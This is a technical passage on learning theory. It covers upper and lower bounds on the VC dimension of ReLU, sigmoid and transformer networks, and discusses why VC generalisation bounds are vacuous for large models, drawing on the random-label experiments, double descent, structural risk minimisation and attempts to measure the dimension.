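The first unit is on if w₁x is positive, and the second is on if w₂x is positive. If both are off, the output is 0. If only one is on, the output is w₃w₁x or w₄w₂x, and if both are on, it is the sum of the two. For a given x, the label depends only on the signs of five polynomials in the weights, two that determine which units are on and three that give the possible nonzero outputs. For n inputs there are 5n polynomials, and the number of labellings the network can produce is at most the number of sign patterns these polynomials can take.

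Most conceivable sign patterns never occur. A polynomial of degree D in one variable is zero at no more than D points, so m of them cut the number line into at most mD + 1 intervals on which all the signs stay the same. Hugh Warren proved a similar result for many variables in 1968. In the form that Goldberg and Jerrum use, m polynomials of degree at most D in W variables have at most (8eDm/W)^W sign patterns, provided that m is at least W. If s polynomials settle the label of each input, then m = sn, and a network can shatter n inputs only if

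2^n ≤ (8eDsn/W)^W

The left side doubles with every extra input, while the right side grows only like n^W, so the inequality fails once n is large enough. Solving it gives

d ≤ 2W · log₂(8eDs)

For the tiny network, with W = 4, D = 2 and s = 5, the bound is 62, but the actual dimension is 2. Multiplying x by a positive number never changes the sign of the output, so all positive inputs get the same label, as do all negative ones. The formula doesn't account for this because it depends only on W, D and s. A better formula based on these three numbers couldn't lower the bound by much, because Goldberg and Jerrum constructed classes whose dimension is within a constant factor of it.

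They also derived a bound from running time. Suppose a program computes the label in t arithmetic and comparison steps. Each arithmetic step at most doubles the degree, and each comparison at most doubles the number of paths through the program. D and s are therefore at most about 2^t, and taking the logarithm gives a bound on the dimension of order W · t. Running a network takes roughly proportional to W steps, so the bound for networks is of order W².

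### How depth enters

Bartlett and colleagues obtained a sharper bound by dividing the weight space into regions one layer at a time. For each of the n inputs, the sum entering a first-layer unit is linear in the weights. Warren's theorem limits the number of regions within which no first-layer unit changes its on/off state on any input. Inside one region, the first layer's outputs are fixed linear functions of the weights. The second layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, so the sums entering its units are polynomials of degree 2, and the signs of these polynomials divide each region further. In general, the sums entering the units of layer i are polynomials of degree i.

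Layer i multiplies the number of regions by at most a factor whose logarithm is about Wᵢ · log(n), where Wᵢ is the number of weights in the first i layers. Since each Wᵢ is at most W, summing these logarithms over L layers gives a VC dimension of at most order WL log W.

For networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, the upper bound is of order W log W regardless of depth. Inside a region, the outputs of a layer are constants, so the polynomials of the next layer contain only that layer's weights. Each weight therefore counts once instead of once for every later layer. Wolfgang Maass showed in 1994 that the VC dimension of some threshold networks reaches order W log W.

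A ReLU network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 88,701 weights, counting biases. The explicit formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 3.9 million on its VC dimension, or 44 per weight. With threshold units instead, the upper bound is about 1.3 million.

### Bit extraction

To show that a ReLU network's VC dimension can grow with depth, Bartlett and colleagues store many labels in the digits of a single weight. Suppose N of the weights are numbers between 0 and 1, each with b binary digits. An input specifies one of these weights and one digit position, and the network outputs that digit. There are N · b such inputs, and each digit can be chosen freely, so the network shatters them all. For example, it stores the labels 1, 0 and 1 as the binary number 0.101.

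The network needs its layers to extract the digits. It finds the first digit by testing whether the number is at least one half. It then subtracts one half if the digit is 1, doubles the result, and repeats the test for the next digit. Each digit takes a constant number of layers, so b can be of order L. Since N can be of order W, this gives a VC dimension of order WL, which Bartlett and two colleagues had already proved in 1998.

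The network in the 2017 paper reads r digits at once. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal intervals and uses five ReLU units per interval to detect which one contains the number. With the best choice of r, the VC dimension rises to order WL log(W/L). The simplest version, which reads one digit at a time, can also shatter many more inputs than it has weights. With 1,000 stored numbers of 10 digits each, it has 1,322 weights and 53 layers and shatters 10,000 inputs.

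Bartlett and colleagues also proved that bit extraction cannot improve on this by more than a constant factor. The last binary digit of successive whole numbers alternates between 0 and 1, so a network that reads the last digit of every b-digit number must switch its output 2^b − 1 times. But the output of a ReLU network with L layers is piecewise linear, with at most (CW/L)^L pieces for some constant C. This limits b to order L log(W/L). No such limit applies to the thresholded sine wave, because a sine changes sign infinitely often.

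Unless a network has almost as many layers (L) as weights (W), log(W/L) and log W differ only by a constant factor, so the largest VC dimension for given W and L is of order WL log W. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the largest VC dimension for given W and number of units U is of order WU.

### Sigmoid units

Many older networks use the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The output of such a network is not a piecewise polynomial in the weights, so Warren's theorem does not apply. Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1993 that the VC dimension of these networks is finite, but their proof gave no explicit bound.

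*Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (Karpinski and Macintyre, 1997) proves an upper bound of order W²U² on the VC dimension of sigmoidal networks with W parameters and U units. It replaces Warren's theorem, which covers only polynomials, with a result of Askold Khovanskii that limits the number of separate pieces in the solution set of equations containing exponentials. Khovanskii's limit includes the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2), where q is the number of exponentials. The proof has to consider up to W inputs at once, and each unit contributes one exponential per input, so q is about WU. The dimension bound depends on the logarithm of this factor, which is about (WU)²/2 and therefore grows with the square of the number of exponentials, whereas it grows only with the logarithm of a polynomial's degree.

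For the network with 88,701 weights, replacing ReLU units with sigmoids raises the upper bound from 3.9 million to about 320 trillion. Nobody has shown that the dimension itself rises nearly this much, and the best lower bound for sigmoid networks is only of order W². Karpinski and Macintyre strongly suspected that Khovanskii's factor could be reduced to about q^q, which would lower the dimension bound to roughly WU log(WU).

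The difficulty with the sigmoid comes from its exponential, not its S shape. Goldberg and Jerrum give a similar curve made from two fractions, 1 − 1/(2z + 2) for positive z and 1/(2 − 2z) for negative z. Their W² bound applies to this curve because a program can compute it with ordinary arithmetic. However, some smooth, steadily rising activation functions give networks an infinite VC dimension.

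The table summarises the bounds on the largest dimension for networks of a given size, leaving out constant factors.

| Activation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU | WL log(W/L) | WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial | WL log(W/L) | WL² + WL log W, or WU if smaller |
| Sigmoid | W² | W²U² |

### Transformers with hard attention

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes a sequence of T tokens, such as words or parts of words. It applies the same weights at every position, so W need not depend on T. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones, and the scores determine how much information it takes from each. In hard attention, a simplification common in theoretical work, the head uses only the position with the highest score,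 or the average if several tie.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, proved that the VC dimension of hard-attention transformers with ReLU units is at most of order WL log(TW), and that some reach order WL log(TW/L). Their upper bound treats each attention choice as another switch. The signs of the differences between pairs of scores determine which position scores highest, and each difference is a polynomial in the weights. A head makes about T³/6 such comparisons per input, or 167 million for 1,000 tokens. Once their signs are fixed, attention copies or averages certain positions, so the output is again a polynomial.

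In Warren's theorem, the number of comparisons appears inside a logarithm, so a count that grows as T³ in the input length T contributes only 3 log T. Each of the L layers contributes a term of order W log T, where W is the number of weights, for a total of order WL log T. For a model with a billion weights, log₂(TW) is about 30 when T = 1 and about 50 when T is a million, so even very long inputs raise the upper bound by only about two-thirds. Bounds that also assume a limit on the size of the weights can avoid this dependence on length entirely. Many recent models use gated units, which multiply two signals. The degree of the polynomials can then double at every layer, which adds another factor of L to the upper bound.

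The proof of the lower bound uses the input as a lookup table. All positions except the last hold a numbered list of every pattern of B binary digits, where B is about log₂ T. To label B inputs, the network stores the number of the pattern that matches their labels. With 1,025 tokens, one stored number supplies 10 labels. A head looks up number r by giving position t the score 2rt − t², which is highest when t = r. The network packs L of these numbers into the digits of a single weight, and each layer looks up one and then shifts the digits to expose the next. If the number of packed weights is proportional to W, the network shatters order WL log T inputs. An earlier lower bound of order log T did not settle whether input length multiplies the dimension or only adds to it.

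Length plays a similar role when a model writes out intermediate steps, or a chain of thought, before answering. If it generates T′ tokens, the last of which is the answer, the network runs T′ times, but the number of training examples it needs does not grow in proportion to T′. Yang and colleagues studied a learner that sees every correct intermediate token and chooses any transformer that predicts each token from the correct ones before it. This is an idealised version of teacher forcing, the standard way to train language models. To get at most a fraction ε of answers wrong, the learner needs on the order of WL log((T + T′)W)/ε examples, ignoring a factor of log(1/ε) and a term for the confidence level.

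In the worst case, no other method of learning from the same data needs substantially fewer examples. Yang and colleagues show this with transformers that write out a table of digit patterns as their intermediate steps and then read the answer from it. The table doesn't depend on the correct answers, so a learner can't infer anything about them from the intermediate steps. Both results assume that some transformer in the class generates every training example perfectly, and neither addresses how hard it is to find that transformer's weights. It is an open question how many examples a learner needs when it is given only the final answers.

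### Softmax attention

Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which weights every position by exponentiating its score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two positions, each one's weight is the sigmoid of its score minus the other's, so the difficulties with exponentials also apply here.

A theorem in a textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett covers any program with W parameters that takes t steps, including exponentials, and gives

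d ≤ t²W · (W + 19 · log₂(9W))

*Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to softmax transformers with layers of fixed width. Both t and W then grow in proportion to L, so the VC dimension is at most of order L⁴. The paper's best lower bound is of order L² and comes from the ReLU networks inside the transformer.

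*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang et al., 2026) keeps the size of the network fixed and lets the input length T grow. It proves an upper bound of order T⁴ and a lower bound of order T on the VC dimension. The upper bound is of order T⁴ because each of T positions computes a score for up to T others, so the number of exponentials is of order T², and Khovanskii's factor squares this. The constant in front of T⁴ depends on the network, so the result does not show how the dimension grows with W.

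The lower bound uses strings of 0s and 1s. The network can give any combination of labels to the T + 1 possible counts of 1s, but each combination needs its own position encoding, the numbers that represent each token's position. Yang and colleagues keep the position encoding fixed, so the difference between growth like T here and growth like log T for hard attention may not be due to softmax.

Upper bounds on the VC dimension can also prove that transformers cannot perform certain tasks. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, studied the task of deciding whether φ(φ(1)) = 1, where a list of T numbers defines the function φ. He treated most of the list as adjustable parameters and showed that any transformer solving the task must shatter T − 1 inputs. By Goldberg and Jerrum's bound, a one-layer softmax transformer can do this only if its width or its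 final ReLU network grows like a power of T. Dooley and colleagues extended this kind of argument to several layers. The class of all functions that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs has a VC dimension of order T⁵. This eventually exceeds any constant times T⁴, so no softmax transformer of fixed size can compute all these functions, even with different weights for each input length.

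### Finite precision and particular architectures

In practice, each weight is stored in a fixed number of bits, b, so a network with W weights has a VC dimension of at most bW. Goldberg and Jerrum mention this bound but call it "unenlightening", because it ignores everything about the class except the number of bits. For practical networks, it is often the best upper bound we have. With 32-bit weights, it is 2.8 million for the network with 88,701 weights, compared with 3.9 million from counting regions. It stays the same if the network uses sigmoid units. For a softmax transformer with a billion 32-bit weights, the bound is 32 billion, while Anthony and Bartlett's formula gives more than 10³⁶, assuming at least one step per weight.

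The cap also holds when arithmetic is rounded, whereas the other upper bounds assume exact arithmetic. Computers round the result of almost every step. Goldberg and Jerrum note that their running-time theorem fails if a program can round a number down to a whole number in a single step. Dooley and colleagues also exclude rounding, but they argue that real transformers do not exploit it, because language models still work well after engineers store their weights at lower precision. It is not known how far below the cap the dimension of a finite-precision network typically lies.

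The lower bounds guarantee a dimension of order W times L only for some specially built networks of a given size, and only up to a constant factor. The University of British Columbia lecture slides *Is ERM enough?* (2023) nevertheless put the dimension of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights and 50 layers, at more than a billion, which is roughly W times L. With 32-bit weights, its dimension cannot exceed about 800 million.

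The upper and lower bounds differ by a large constant factor even for the specially built networks. When W is much larger than L, the networks that Bartlett and colleagues construct shatter about WL log₂(W/L)/16 inputs, but their upper bound for networks of the same size is more than ten times higher.

For an ordinary architecture, a lower bound requires a separate construction. In the network with 784 inputs, each of the 100 first-layer units can act as a half-space, and the later layers can output 1 if any of these units is on. Suppose the boundaries of the half-spaces touch a sphere at different points, and each boundary contains 784 inputs in general position, very close to where it touches. Tilting a boundary slightly can then put any selection of its own inputs on the positive side without affecting the others. The network therefore shatters all 78,400 inputs. With exact arithmetic,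 its VC dimension is between 78,400 and 3.9 million.

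## Why the VC bound is loose for large models

The VC bound on the generalisation gap is of order √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples, so it is useful only when n is much larger than d. Engineers usually train large networks on far fewer examples than this requires, yet the networks often generalise well. This does not contradict the theorem, which has to hold for every source of data and every function in the class, including cases where the gap is very large.

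### The bound for two real models

The following estimates set the constants in √(d/n) to 1 and omit the ln n factor, so they are lower than the bounds the theorem guarantees.

AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in computer vision, has about 60 million weights. As Tsilivis and Zou (2023), in *On the Generalization of Neural Networks*, point out, it generalises after training on only 1.2 million labelled images. Nobody knows its exact VC dimension. Taking d = W is generous, because the largest dimension for ReLU networks of a given size is of order WL log W. Even so, √(60/1.2) is about 7, which is a guaranteed gap of no more than 700 percentage points. Getting it down to 10 points would take 6 billion images. (AlexNet chooses among 1,000 categories and the VC dimension is for two labels, but the versions for more labels have the same problem.)

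For language models, the estimated gap depends heavily on the bound used for d. Consider a transformer with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion tokens. If d were equal to W, the gap would be √(1/20), or about 0.22. But the upper bound that Yang and colleagues proved for hard-attention transformers is of order WL log(TW), where T is the input length. For an input of 4,096 tokens, the natural logarithm of TW is about 33, and the estimate rises to √(80 · 33/20), or about 11.5. The proven upper bounds for ordinary softmax attention are much larger still.

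Counting bits gives a tighter bound here, as it did for smaller networks. With 16-bit weights there are at most 2^(16W) different models, and the finite-class bound, whose constants are exact, gives a gap of √(16 · ln 2/40), or 0.53. That would be a weak but real guarantee on the share of next tokens the model gets wrong.

However, it assumes that the tokens are independent examples, whereas the words of a document depend heavily on one another. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes bounds for dependent data, which reduce the effective number of observations according to their mutual dependence. If, as a rough guess, a document of 1,000 tokens counts as one independent example, then n is 1.4 billion, there are 50 weights per example, as for AlexNet, and the finite-class bound is about 17.

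### Why a sharper proof would not help

Some of this excess comes from loose steps in the proof. The ghost-sample argument introduces a factor of four, and when the training error is close to zero, other versions of the theorem have the gap shrink like d/n instead of √(d/n). If d is a tenth of n, using d/n lowers the estimate from 32% to 10%. For AlexNet, where d/n is 50, it raises the estimate.

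Improvements of this kind can't tighten the bound much. On d shattered points, any learner's average error is at least (d − n)/(2d), which is 49% for d = 60 million and n = 1.2 million. Any guarantee for AlexNet that depends only on d and n must allow for an error rate this high, because some data distributions produce it.

When there are more examples than dimensions, noisy labels produce a similar limit. Suppose each of the d shattered points gets label 1 with probability slightly above or slightly below one half. Each point appears about n/d times in the sample, so its observed share of 1s fluctuates by roughly √(d/n). If the probability differs from one half by less than that, a learner cannot reliably tell which label is more likely, and its error exceeds the best possible by order √(d/n). *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) proves lower bounds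 of this type for any algorithm that selects a rule from the class. The d/ε² in the number of examples is therefore necessary in the worst case, and removing logarithms or improving constants won't make the bound useful for large networks.

Most of the looseness arises because the theorem covers every data distribution, including shattered points labelled by coin flips, which photographs do not resemble. A given network trained on a given number of images will typically make more mistakes on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) than on MNIST (handwritten digits), and more still if the labels are corrupted, but the VC bound is the same in all these cases. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) sets as its first requirement for a good theory that its predictions follow such differences.

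The bound also covers every function in the class, including those that training never reaches. If AlexNet were trained on its 1.2 million correctly labeled images together with many millions of other photographs with wrong labels, it would probably do well on the original images and badly on most new ones. Ordinary training doesn't produce this function, but some setting of the weights does, so a bound for the whole class must allow for the gap between its training and test error. The bound is therefore the same whether the learner uses gradient descent (the standard method, which adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the training loss) or deliberately searches for the worst function that fits the data.

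### Training on random labels

If gradient descent can reach only a small part of the class, the dimension of that part is what matters, and it might be low. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers with the same settings on the true labels and on a copy of the data with every label replaced by a random one.

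The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, so random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The table shows the results without data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or altered copies of the images) and without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All five networks had zero training error on the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
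|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| The same without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 18.0% | 0% | 89.9% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks also reached zero training error when pure noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, with more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

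Regularisation, meaning any technique that favours simpler solutions, did not explain the difference between the two runs. Random crops and weight decay together lowered the small Inception's test error on the true labels from 14.3% to 11.0%, but the network generalised well without them. With regularisers on, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels. AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when weight decay was on.

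Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + k weights can give any labels to any n distinct inputs with k coordinates. The construction projects the inputs onto a line where they land at n different positions. The j-th of n hidden units switches on just before the j-th position, so the output there depends only on the outgoing weights of the first j units. One can therefore choose the outgoing weights one at a time, in order, to produce the desired labels. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 coordinates each, 103,072 weights are enough. A VC dimension of at least 50,000 requires the network to shatter only one set of 50,000 images, but this network shatters every set of 50,000 distinct images.

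### What follows from the experiment

The argument against the VC bound has four premises:

1. The two runs share the network, the training algorithm, its settings, the images and the number of examples. Only the labels differ.
2. Random labels are a legitimate source of data for the theorem, because the examples are still independent draws from one distribution.
3. On this source the gap is about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that high, apart from the small probability δ that it fails.
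4. The VC bound depends only on d, n and δ, so its value is the same for the true labels.

The VC bound therefore cannot guarantee a gap as small as the 14 points that the small Inception has on the true labels, whatever the network's VC dimension and however tight the proof. The same argument applies to any other measure that ignores the labels.

The random-label results also show that training is not limited to a simple part of the class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if the reachable functions formed a simple class, the high true error on random labels would have shown up as a high training error. Instead, training reached functions that fit the noise.

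A weaker version of the reply is still possible. The function that training reaches depends on the labels, and perhaps true labels lead to a simple region of the class while random labels lead to a complicated one. A bound that depends on the region could then be low for true labels and high for random ones. Zhang and colleagues leave room for this when they write that the reasoning applies to the VC dimension "unless we further restrict the network". Mikhail Belkin, whom Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, likewise notes that the experiment does not yet rule out bounds that depend on the data, such as margin bounds.

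Networks trained on random labels, as in this experiment, can do more than memorise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that they also learn properties of the images themselves. Starting from their weights can help a network learn new images, though under some conditions it hurts. This does not affect the four premises, which concern only error rates.

Sterkenburg and colleagues add an argument that needs no experiment. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible classifier has an error rate of q. A network that fits every training label has zero training error and a true error of at least q, so the gap between the two is at least q however much data it has. Their conclusion that any bound on the gap would be vacuous is too strong if "vacuous" has its usual meaning, because with q = 5% a bound of 10% would be valid and informative.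 But the argument does rule out a bound that shrinks to zero as the data grows. The VC bound shrinks to zero for any fixed class of finite dimension, so such a class cannot keep fitting every noisy label indefinitely. To fit them all, engineers must enlarge the network so that its VC dimension rises almost in proportion to the number of training examples.

### Double descent

For a long time, statisticians used the VC bound as a guide to how large a model should be. A larger class has a lower training error but a larger dimension, so the sum of the training error and the bound on the gap first falls and then rises. If the test error follows the same U shape, the best model is at the bottom of the U, well below the size at which the class can fit all the training data.

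*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) drew attention to a second fall in test error as models grow. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Belkin and his co-authors named this double descent, although *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces observations of it back to 1989.

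Linear models show how adding parameters can improve predictions even after a model fits its training data exactly. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of N features, and least squares chooses the weights to fit n noisy examples. When N is well below n, the model can't fit the noise and averages most of it out. When N equals n, usually exactly one setting of the weights fits every example, and those weights are often huge, which makes predictions on new inputs erratic. When N is larger than n, infinitely many settings fit, and the standard method selects the one with the smallest weights. Adding a feature can't increase this minimum, because the old solution is still available with a weight of zero on the new feature. Smaller weights tend to make predictions smoother.

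Meanwhile the VC dimension of the class rises throughout. This conflicts with the U-shaped reading but not with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit that can rise while the test error falls. As Sterkenburg and colleagues put it, finite capacity is necessary for a *guarantee* of generalisation that covers all sources of data, and a learner may generalise without such a guarantee.

Researchers disagree about how much double descent matters. According to *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found it across many tasks and architectures, and also during a single training run, with a stronger effect when more labels were wrong. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models, perhaps because common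 practices such as early stopping remove it. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues that for several simpler methods the second descent disappears when test error is plotted against an effective number of parameters instead of the actual number. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this last paper does not deal with deep networks.

The main difficulty for the VC bound is its growth with model size, not the peak. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that the gap hardly changes with size once models are large enough. But the estimate √(W/n) more than triples whenever the number of weights grows tenfold.

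### Counting labellings on typical data

The VC bound uses the growth function, which counts labellings on the worst possible set of points, but the ghost-sample proof needs only the average number of labellings on points drawn from the actual source. Vapnik and Chervonenkis already had a corresponding logarithmic measure, the VC entropy, which takes the source into account. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) recall in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* that the original condition for uniform convergence used the VC entropy rather than the VC dimension.

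This can tighten the bound considerably. For half-spaces on 784-pixel images, 10,000 examples give a vacuous bound of 2.5 on the gap. If all the images lay in a flat 10-dimensional subspace, the half-spaces could label them in only as many ways as half-spaces in 10 dimensions, and the bound would be 0.30. But nobody knows the source of the data, so the average is as hard to find as the true error. People usually use the growth function instead.

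The random-label experiments suggest that even the exact average would not help for neural networks. A network that fits random labels on n training images at least half the time can produce at least half of the 2^n labellings of those images. With that many labellings, the VC bound is at least √(8 · ln 2), or about 2.4, for any n.

### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik's other remedy is structural risk minimisation. The learner uses a series of nested classes, H₁ ⊂ H₂ ⊂ H₃ ⊂ …, with VC dimensions d₁, d₂, d₃, …, instead of a single class. Each class has its own VC bound. If each of K bounds fails with probability at most δ/K, then by the union bound all K hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner picks the function that minimises its training error plus the bound on the generalisation gap for the smallest class that contains it.

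Searching many classes increases the gap only slightly. For half-spaces in 10 dimensions and 10,000 examples, spreading δ over 100 classes raises it from 0.301 to 0.307. A learner that finds a good function in a small class gets the guarantee for that class, even if the largest class is enormous. The random-label argument does not rule out this kind of bound. However, the nested classes must be fixed before anyone sees the data, and the guarantee is only good if the learner finds a function with low training error in a class of low dimension.

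Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, tried the method at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s, on 1,200 images of handwritten digits, half for training and half for testing. They ordered linear classifiers by the size of their weights, which they controlled with weight decay of strength γ, and estimated the capacity at each strength as

the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ) over all directions i

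where λᵢ measures how much the training images vary in direction i. A direction with much more variation than γ counts as almost a full dimension, and one with much less hardly counts. At the best strength, the estimated capacity was a third of the number of weights, and the test error fell from 12.7% to 6.3%. When they added products of pairs of pixels as inputs and blurred the images slightly, the classifier had 66,049 weights but an estimated capacity of only 196, with a test error of 0.8%.

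The same strength minimised both the VC bound and the test error, so the bound was useful for choosing between models, but it was nearly worthless as a guarantee. For low training error, Guyon and colleagues take the gap to be proportional to d(ln(2n/d) + 1)/n, which is 0.92 for d = 196 and n = 600. They had to rescale the guaranteed error to plot it on the same graph as the test error.

The estimated capacity of 196 is not a VC dimension either, because restricting a linear classifier to small weights does not change its VC dimension. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes none of the labels, so classifiers with small weights can produce every labelling that the others can. The estimate is lower because it depends on the training images and on how weight decay acts on them, neither of which the VC theorem covers.

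### Measuring the dimension

Because formulas based on architecture gave such high values, Vapnik, Levin and LeCun proposed measuring the VC dimension, d, by experiment in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine* (1994). Their method looks at the largest possible difference between one classifier's error rates on two samples. If the samples are small relative to d, some classifier gets everything right on one sample and everything wrong on the other. As the samples grow, the largest possible difference shrinks, and they infer d from how fast it shrinks.

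McDonald and colleagues set out the procedure in steps:

1. Generate 2n labelled examples and split them into two halves.
2. Flip all the labels in the second half.
3. Train the classifier on both halves together.
4. Restore the flipped labels, and record the difference between the error rates on the two halves.
5. Repeat this many times for several values of n, average the differences for each n, and find the value of d whose theoretical curve fits the averages best.

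Flipping the labels in the second half of the data turns the search for the largest difference in error between the two halves into ordinary training. A mistake on a flipped label is a correct answer on the original one, so the training error on the combined data is half of (1 + error on the first half − error on the second half), where both errors are measured against the original labels. Minimising the training error therefore maximises the amount by which the second half's error exceeds the first's.

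The theoretical curve depends only on r = n/d. It equals 1 up to r = ½, and after that it is

0.16 · (ln(2r) + 1)/(r − 0.15) · (1 + √(1 + 1.2 · (r − 0.15)/(ln(2r) + 1)))

The theory gives the general form, but Vapnik and colleagues found the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically. The curve falls to 0.72 when n equals d, 0.29 when n is 5d and 0.19 when n is 10d. An average difference of 0.29 between halves of 500 examples each would therefore suggest a dimension of 100.

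For linear classifiers, the method recovered the correct VC dimension, the number of inputs plus one, regardless of how the data were generated. Guyon and colleagues, who had used the method before its publication, found that its estimates agreed well with their weight-decay formula. But the estimates were noisy. *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design* attributes the noise to the variability of random samples and looks for better sample sizes. Mpoudeu and Clarke (2018), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, suggest that the method never became popular because it was too unstable. They developed a more stable version for predicting numerical quantities, which was competitive with standard model-selection methods.

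An estimate also cannot simply replace d in the VC bound, because it is not an upper limit on the true dimension. McDonald and colleagues proved how far the estimate is likely to be from the true dimension and added a corresponding safety margin. But their formula already requires an upper limit M on the dimension, and estimating the dimension to within a tenth of M with 95% confidence would take at least 20 million training runs.

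A more basic problem is that measuring the VC dimension of a large network would still leave the VC bound vacuous. The procedure flips the labels of a random half of a two-category dataset, which makes the labels random, so it is nearly the same as the experiment of Zhang and colleagues. If a network fits 50,000 random labels, its error rates on the two halves of 25,000 differ by 1, and its measured dimension is at least 50,000, the size of the training set.

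Others read the dimension off from how well a model actually learns. *Quantifying the Value of Constructive Induction, Knowledge, and Noise Filtering* (2026) defines the effective dimension of a learning problem as the d for which

n = 2d · ln(6/ε)/(ε(1 − √ε))

examples lead to an error rate of ε. The small Inception, with a 14.3% error rate after 50,000 examples, would have an effective dimension of about 590, compared with 1.6 million weights. This is a way to summarise a learning curve and to compare problems. It can't provide a guarantee, because calculating it requires the error rate that the guarantee is supposed to limit.

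*On the Effective VC Dimension* (Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik, 1994) cautions that an effective dimension makes sense only if the real gap between training error and true error follows a formula of the same shape as the VC bound. It also notes that the traditional bound "widely overestimates" the error. The paper instead bounds the difference between the errors on a training set and a particular test set, rather than the difference from the true error. This bound depends on the data and the algorithm, is much tighter, and doesn't need the usual independence assumption, but it doesn't cover data outside the two sets.

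### A defence of VC theory

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, reject the whole case against the VC dimension. They argue that critics use the wrong form of the bound and the wrong value of d. For zero training error, their preferred form limits the true error to

(a₁/n) · (d · (ln(a₂n/d) + 1) + ½ · ln n)

with probability 1 − 4/√n. For a linear classifier on N features, they take d to be at most min(‖w‖², N) + 1, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, provided that the data lie in a ball of radius 1. While N is small, d grows with N. Beyond the interpolation threshold the weights shrink, so ‖w‖² takes over and d falls. On this account, double descent is a rise and fall in the VC dimension.

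They tested this on 800 images of the digits 5 and 8, using random ReLU features and a linear classifier. For least squares, the threshold was at about 800 features, as expected, and the calculated curve had the same two descents as the test error. They report similar results for four other datasets, including photographs and recordings of brain activity. When they corrupted some of the labels, the sum of squared weights, ‖w‖², rose, the second descent flattened, and the best small model beat the large ones. In these experiments, ‖w‖² clearly follows the test error, while the number of features does not.

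The agreement in level is less impressive, because it depends on the constants. With 2,000 features, ‖w‖² was 3.3 and the test error was 3.7%. The theory's worst-case constants, a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 2, give a limit of 17%. Lee and Cherkassky recommend 3 and 1 for real data, which give 11%, and suggest 1 and 1 for clean data, which give 3.8%. They chose these smaller constants to match test errors on several datasets, and they report that the constants for clean data underestimate the error when labels are noisy. A curve adjusted in this way models the test error, but no theorem guarantees that it is an upper limit. The confidence level for 800 examples is also only 86%.

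The conditions for the 17% limit do not seem to hold, though even that limit would be a remarkable guarantee for a model with more features than examples. Lee and Cherkassky scaled each feature to lie between −1 and 1 and assumed this put the data in a ball of radius 1. But a vector of 2,000 such features can have a length of up to √2,000, or about 45. For a ball of radius R, the formula uses R²‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖², so this term could be up to 2,000 times as large. With the worst-case constants, the limit is below 100% only if the average squared feature value is less than about 0.006.

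They extend the account to trained networks, including a small convolutional one, by using only the squared weights of the output layer as the dimension. They present this as a hypothesis and restrict it to wide networks and cleanly separable data. However, halving the output weights of a ReLU network and doubling the signals that reach them divides the supposed dimension by four without changing the function.

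Lee and Cherkassky write that the VC dimension "certainly depends on SGD algorithm" (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). One could define the class as the functions that the algorithm can reach, but for the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, this set includes functions that fit random labels, so its dimension is also high. For linear classifiers on N features, the VC dimension is N + 1 and keeps rising throughout the second descent. Lee and Cherkassky's formula with ‖w‖² counts only the labellings that a classifier can produce while keeping every point's score at least 1 away from the boundary. This is a different measure of capacity, and a proof that uses it must account for the margin by which the classifier gets each training example right.

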